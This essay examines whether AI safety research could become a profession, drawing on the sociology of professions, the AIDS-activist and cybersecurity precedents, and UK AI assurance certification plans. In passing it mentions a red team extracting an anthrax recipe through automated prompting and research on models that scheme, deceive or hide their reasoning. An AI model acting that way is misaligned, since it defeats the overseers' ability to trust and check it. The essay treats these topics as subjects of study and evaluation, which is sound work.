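Sixteen years after the article appeared, Wilensky (1980) wrote in *This Week's Citation Classic* that readers had overlooked its most original point. He had argued that an occupation has the best claim to authority when its knowledge is neither so vague that laypeople already have it nor so specific that someone could easily program it, and when practitioners must learn part of it by working under supervision. The research judgement that Gleave thinks takes five years to acquire fits this description well, but much routine testing does not. The British red team, for example, got its anthrax recipe with a program that sent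 the prompts automatically. If AI safety researchers gain professional authority, it will probably rest on deciding what to test and what the results mean.

Wilensky also argued that working for a large organisation weakens professionals' commitment to serving the public more than it threatens their independence. There is some evidence of this at AI companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication, mostly for optics, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A strong profession might help a researcher resist such pressure, because its members would answer to someone besides their employer.

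### Rival claims to the same work

Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) criticised the idea that occupations develop one by one through a fixed series of steps. Abbott thought they compete for jurisdiction, his term for control of particular problems. An occupation can win jurisdiction through the law, public opinion or everyday practice in the workplace, partly by persuading others to see the problem in its own terms. The result may be a monopoly, but rivals can also divide the work, or one group can work under another.

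Several occupations have a plausible claim to checking advanced AI:

| Group | How it tends to see the problem | Its main advantage |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety researchers | The model may have dangerous abilities or unintended aims | Detailed knowledge of advanced models |
| Cybersecurity staff | Attackers may break into the system or use it as a weapon | Established testing methods, certificates and clearances |
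| Auditors | A company has made claims that need independent evidence | Rules on independence and many existing clients |
| Lawyers | The company has legal duties and may have broken them | A licensed profession that already interprets the law |
| Engineers | The product could injure the public | An existing licence for safety-critical work |

The clearest evidence of rivalry comes from AI assurance. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who audit or evaluate AI, write standards for it or train others to do so. The interviewees agreed that the work requires technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience managing risk, and that few people have all three. They disagreed about what the work consists of. People with a background in finance wanted to reserve the word "audit" for a process with precise rules and consequences, while others used it as shorthand.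 Interviewees broadly wanted common standards, but several thought their own organisation was best placed to write them.

Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but the disagreement is the kind Abbott described. The most advanced models also make it harder for any single group to win the dispute. Some interviewees thought these models could pose new risks, such as deception or help with biological weapons, that need different methods and experts. One said evaluation practices for AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

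Public employers have mostly divided AI safety work by specialty. The EU's AI Office hires lawyers and technologists under separate job descriptions, and the American testing centre has separate teams for biology and cyber attacks. When NIST classifies one testing job under computer science and a similar one under IT management, it is also deciding, perhaps unintentionally, which occupation the work belongs to.

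AI safety researchers have rivals within computer science too. Some specialists in natural language processing complained to Transformer that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and "reinvent" existing methods. The field's boundaries are also in dispute. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers a simple definition that counts any research aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but points out that this conflicts with how many AI safety researchers talk about their own work. The definition would include someone who studies bias in hiring software, and a professional body would have to decide whether to admit that person before it could write an exam.

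### Closure and pay

A profession can protect the public and its own members' incomes at the same time. Max Weber described how a group competing for jobs or customers may use some characteristic of its rivals, such as a lack of schooling, to exclude them. Sociologists call this social closure. Weber thought diplomas and exams were spreading in his day because people with diplomas wanted to limit the number of candidates for good posts, and he doubted that a sudden desire for education explained the trend.

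Randall Collins argued in *The Credential Society* (1979) that people learn most skills at work and that American employers had raised their educational requirements much faster than jobs had become more difficult. As more people obtain a qualification, it becomes less useful for standing out, so employers ask for a higher one. Something similar could happen to AI safety fellowships. So many fellows are competing for a small number of public posts that a single fellowship may soon be too common to set an applicant apart.

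The effect of closure on pay is hard to measure, since a restricted occupation may pay well simply because its members are more skilled. Grusky and Weeden proposed to separate the two explanations, and Kim Weeden's resulting 2002 study examined five closure devices across 488 American occupations: licences, educational credentials, voluntary certificates, associations and trade unions. Occupations that used these devices generally paid more, even after Weeden allowed for differences in workers' education and experience. Bol and Weeden (2013), in *Occupational Closure and Wage Inequality in Germany and the United Kingdom*, also found that closure raised average pay in both countries. LSE's *College majors can help unlock certain jobs* (2024) explains that a credential can both indicate quality and restrict competition, so requiring one may help customers but also raise their bills.

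Not everyone finds this effect. Work in Progress' *Occupational licensing has no effect on wages, but does increase access* (2017) describes research in which more women entered licensed occupations. A published list of requirements may be easier for outsiders to meet than an unwritten expectation that they know the right people. However, women in these occupations tended to be in the lower-paid jobs, and licensing could also discourage people from trying new ways of working. That would be a serious problem in AI safety, where researchers are still inventing the methods.

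There is little sign that AI safety researchers are trying to keep their numbers down. Their funders pay for fellowships and free courses that bring in competitors. But the community has informal ways of restricting entry. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, people must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators do not consider a professional job in alignment enough. This matters much less than a hiring rule because the forum is not an employer, although membership may help people become known to those who hire.

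### An employer's rule and a licence

An employer's entry rule applies only to that employer's jobs. NIST can require a degree for a computer science post, but someone without one can still test models at a non-profit or in another NIST post. A licence, by contrast, applies to the whole occupation, so a doctor who loses theirs cannot simply move to another hospital.

Employers' hiring requirements can be hard to tell apart from legal licensing when few employers control access to the work. Only a handful of organisations can test unreleased models with the safeguards removed. If all of them required a doctorate, researchers without one could not do this testing anywhere, even though no law forbade it. This has not happened, because the organisations' hiring rules differ so much.

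The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wants something closer to a true licence in the United States. It proposes that everyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees AI that directly affects public safety should meet the standards for licensed engineers. States normally expect those engineers to have an accredited degree, pass exams and gain several years of supervised experience. Few community-trained researchers would meet these conditions, and many computer science professors wouldn't either. "Oversee" could also cover government testers, depending on how lawmakers defined it.

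A licence requirement for safety research would be very hard to enforce, since anyone with a computer can download an open model and look for faults in it. Governments could more easily restrict who may sign a formal safety report. Accountancy works roughly this way. Many people keep accounts, but only registered auditors may sign the legally required audit of a large company. Under such a rule, a self-taught researcher could still find dangerous behaviour, but someone else would have to certify the result.

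### The culture of AI safety

An occupation can have a strong shared identity without licences or exams. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that four kinds of activity in AI safety have merged several overlapping groups into one "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The activities are web forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. The groups include effective altruists and longtermists, who give great weight to the interests of future generations.

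In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed explained that her team's research began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. The team noticed that many people in AI safety came from the same few subjects, including computer science, mathematics, physics and philosophy, and had read the same books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. People in the field posted research online without peer review and quickly built on each other's results. The community also had its own charities, think tanks and polling organisations.

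This is useful evidence that AI safety has some of the culture of a profession. Newcomers learn what to read, which problems matter and whose opinion counts, and that knowledge can help them get a job as much as a formal qualification would. But the study started with a fund committed to effective altruism, so it was likely to find people with effective altruist ideas. It may miss a biologist or security specialist who joined a government team in 2025 and has never read the forums. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so it is hard to tell how unusual the pattern is, since physicists and economists share reading lists too. Ahmed is openly critical of the field and called the public release of ChatGPT "a marketing stunt", a view that many AI safety researchers would reject.

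The study drew few substantive replies on LessWrong, the forum where much of the community meets. One of the few commenters complained that the main point was hard to find in the introduction. Other researchers, closer to the field, have made similar criticisms. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal who works on AI safety, listed the reasons non-academic colleagues gave for avoiding mainstream conferences, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Transformer also describes a 2025 paper that compares research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, to the ape language studies of fifty years ago, when enthusiastic researchers read too much into what they saw. The paper calls for stronger evidence because it takes the risk seriously.

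### What medicine has that AI lacks

In a 2019 article, *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, the Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt doubted that AI developers could regulate themselves through ethical principles, as doctors partly do. Mittelstadt's reason was that AI development lacked four things that medicine has: a common aim and legal duties to the people it serves, a long professional history with settled norms, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and strong ways to hold practitioners to account.

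The article was about developers in general. AI safety researchers do somewhat better on the first point because they share the aim of preventing harm, but they have no equivalent of the patient to whom a doctor owes a clear duty. A safety researcher at an AI company works for the business whose product might cause the harm. The field is also only about 25 years old, and its methods are unsettled.

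Accountability is the largest gap. A medical regulator can investigate a doctor and bar them from practising, but no similar body covers people who test AI. Government employment partly fills this gap, since British civil servants have to follow a code of conduct and can lose their jobs for breaking it. This protection ends when they leave, so a tester dismissed for hiding a result could, in principle, do the same work for a private firm the following month.

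Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI as one remedy. Licensing would create a way to punish misconduct, but it would not supply the missing methods, and an exam could do harm if it tested methods that later proved unreliable.

### How AIDS activists gained standing

In the 1980s and 1990s, American AIDS activists with no medical training won a say in how scientists tested new drugs. Some became full voting members of committees at the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, identifies four tactics behind their success:

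1. They learned the language of medical science well enough to argue with specialists.
2. They presented themselves as the representatives of people with AIDS or HIV, whose cooperation researchers needed.
3. They combined scientific arguments with ethical ones. For example, they said that including more women and minorities in trials was fairer and would also make the results apply to more patients.
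4. They took sides in disputes that already divided scientists, such as whether trials should use carefully selected patients or a more realistic mixture.

Community-trained AI safety researchers have relied heavily on the first tactic, and they share some of the AIDS activists' advantages. Epstein notes that the communities behind AIDS activism included many doctors, scientists and other educated people, as well as middle-class men with political influence and fundraising skill. AI safety has wealthy donors, and almost everyone who applies to MATS has been to university. Neither case shows that talent alone is enough to get an outsider accepted.

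The second tactic is much harder to copy. A drug trial could fail if patients refused to take part or secretly broke its rules, which gave activists something to bargain with. AI safety researchers do not represent any group whose cooperation AI companies need, and they usually depend on the companies for access to models.

The activists also gained influence without becoming government scientists, since a committee seat required neither a medical degree nor a government job. The EU's scientific panel on AI could offer self-taught experts a similar role, though advisers cannot replace full-time testers. The activists' success also divided them, because those who mastered the science gradually became experts, which separated them from those who had not.

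### The precedent of cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is a closer match, since many of its early specialists taught themselves and governments later had to decide how to certify them. In 2013 an expert committee advised the US government to go slowly. In National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013), it concluded that the field was too broad to be one profession and was changing too fast for rigid standards. It proposed that governments should professionalise a particular occupation within cybersecurity only under three conditions:

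- **Stability.** The occupation has well-defined duties, skills, career paths and ethical standards.
- **A known problem.** There is credible evidence that practitioners lack skills, legitimacy or accountability.
- **A net benefit.** The gain in quality outweighs the loss of people whom the new requirements would keep out.

The committee also warned that standards might be out of date by the time everyone agreed on them, and that a certificate could make employers too confident about who was best for a job. It suggested encouraging certificates before requiring them.

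AI safety research does not currently meet the first condition. A 2023 description of an AI tester's job would have included little about directing AI agents, which UK AISI now expects of some recruits. The second condition is harder to assess because employers publish so little about how well their staff perform. Some specialities may qualify sooner than others. Checking whether a company followed its own written safety procedure is a fairly stable task, unlike looking for signs that a model is hiding its reasoning.

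The US Defense Department began requiring people in many cybersecurity jobs to hold an approved commercial certificate in the mid-2000s, before the field had settled. In 2023 it introduced broader rules, under which a degree, a training course or a certificate can meet the basic requirement, and supervisors also assess people on the job. The older system was strict, but it was not necessarily bad for self-taught people, because some of the approved certificates, such as CompTIA's Security+, had no degree requirement and could be earned by passing an exam. Programmers cannot qualify this way under Article 82 of the EU's staff rules.

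### Certificates in AI governance and audit

Several bodies now sell certificates to people who oversee AI. The engineering association IEEE offers one in AI ethics to anyone with at least a year's experience of using AI at work. Candidates take a course and an exam, which together cost non-members $1,448 if they study alone. They must renew the certificate after three years. It covers accountability, transparency, privacy and bias. IEEE aims it at AI developers and at other professionals, including insurers, lawyers and human resources staff. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, certifies people in AI governance. ISACA, an association of technology auditors, offers a certificate in AI audit to people who already hold a recognised audit qualification.

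Older professions have also added AI to their training. British institutes for finance professionals, actuaries, computing specialists and accountants each offer a course based on a common syllabus, according to *695th Lord Mayor's Ethical AI Initiative*. Abbott would probably see this as several occupations extending their claims to the same area of work.

Employers have little evidence that these certificates identify capable people. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found the quality of existing certificates difficult to judge. None came from an organisation approved by the national accreditation service.

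There is little sign that public employers ask for professional certificates when they recruit AI safety researchers. UK AISI has named MATS as a useful signal, but MATS does not issue a professional certificate. The Alan Turing Institute accepted relevant certificates in place of a degree for its post on AI and hacking, but the cybersecurity field has had decades to establish which certificates employers respect.

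This could change in Britain. The government estimates that AI assurance already employs about 12,500 people there, far more than UK AISI does. Its plan distinguishes certification, in which people study for a qualification, from registration, in which an authority checks their existing skills and experience against a standard. The government considers it too early to create a regulated body and suggests starting with auditing because it is relatively mature.

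In June 2026 the department set up a consortium to lay the groundwork for an AI assurance profession. Its first-year tasks include a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills practitioners need and a registration process, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the group. The other founding members include the national standards and accreditation bodies, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which published *Going pro?*. None of the founders grew out of the AI safety community. UK AISI is involved in related work on measurement and innovation, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

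The same department therefore runs an institute that hires AI testers without asking for a degree and sponsors a group that is deciding what qualified AI assurers should know. The register will be voluntary, and UK AISI has no obligation to use it. But if the department later prefers registered people for public testing work, and registration requires an accredited degree or years in an audit firm, many community-trained researchers would be shut out of work they can already do. If they could instead register on the basis of published evaluations and a practical test, they would gain a credential that other employers could recognise.
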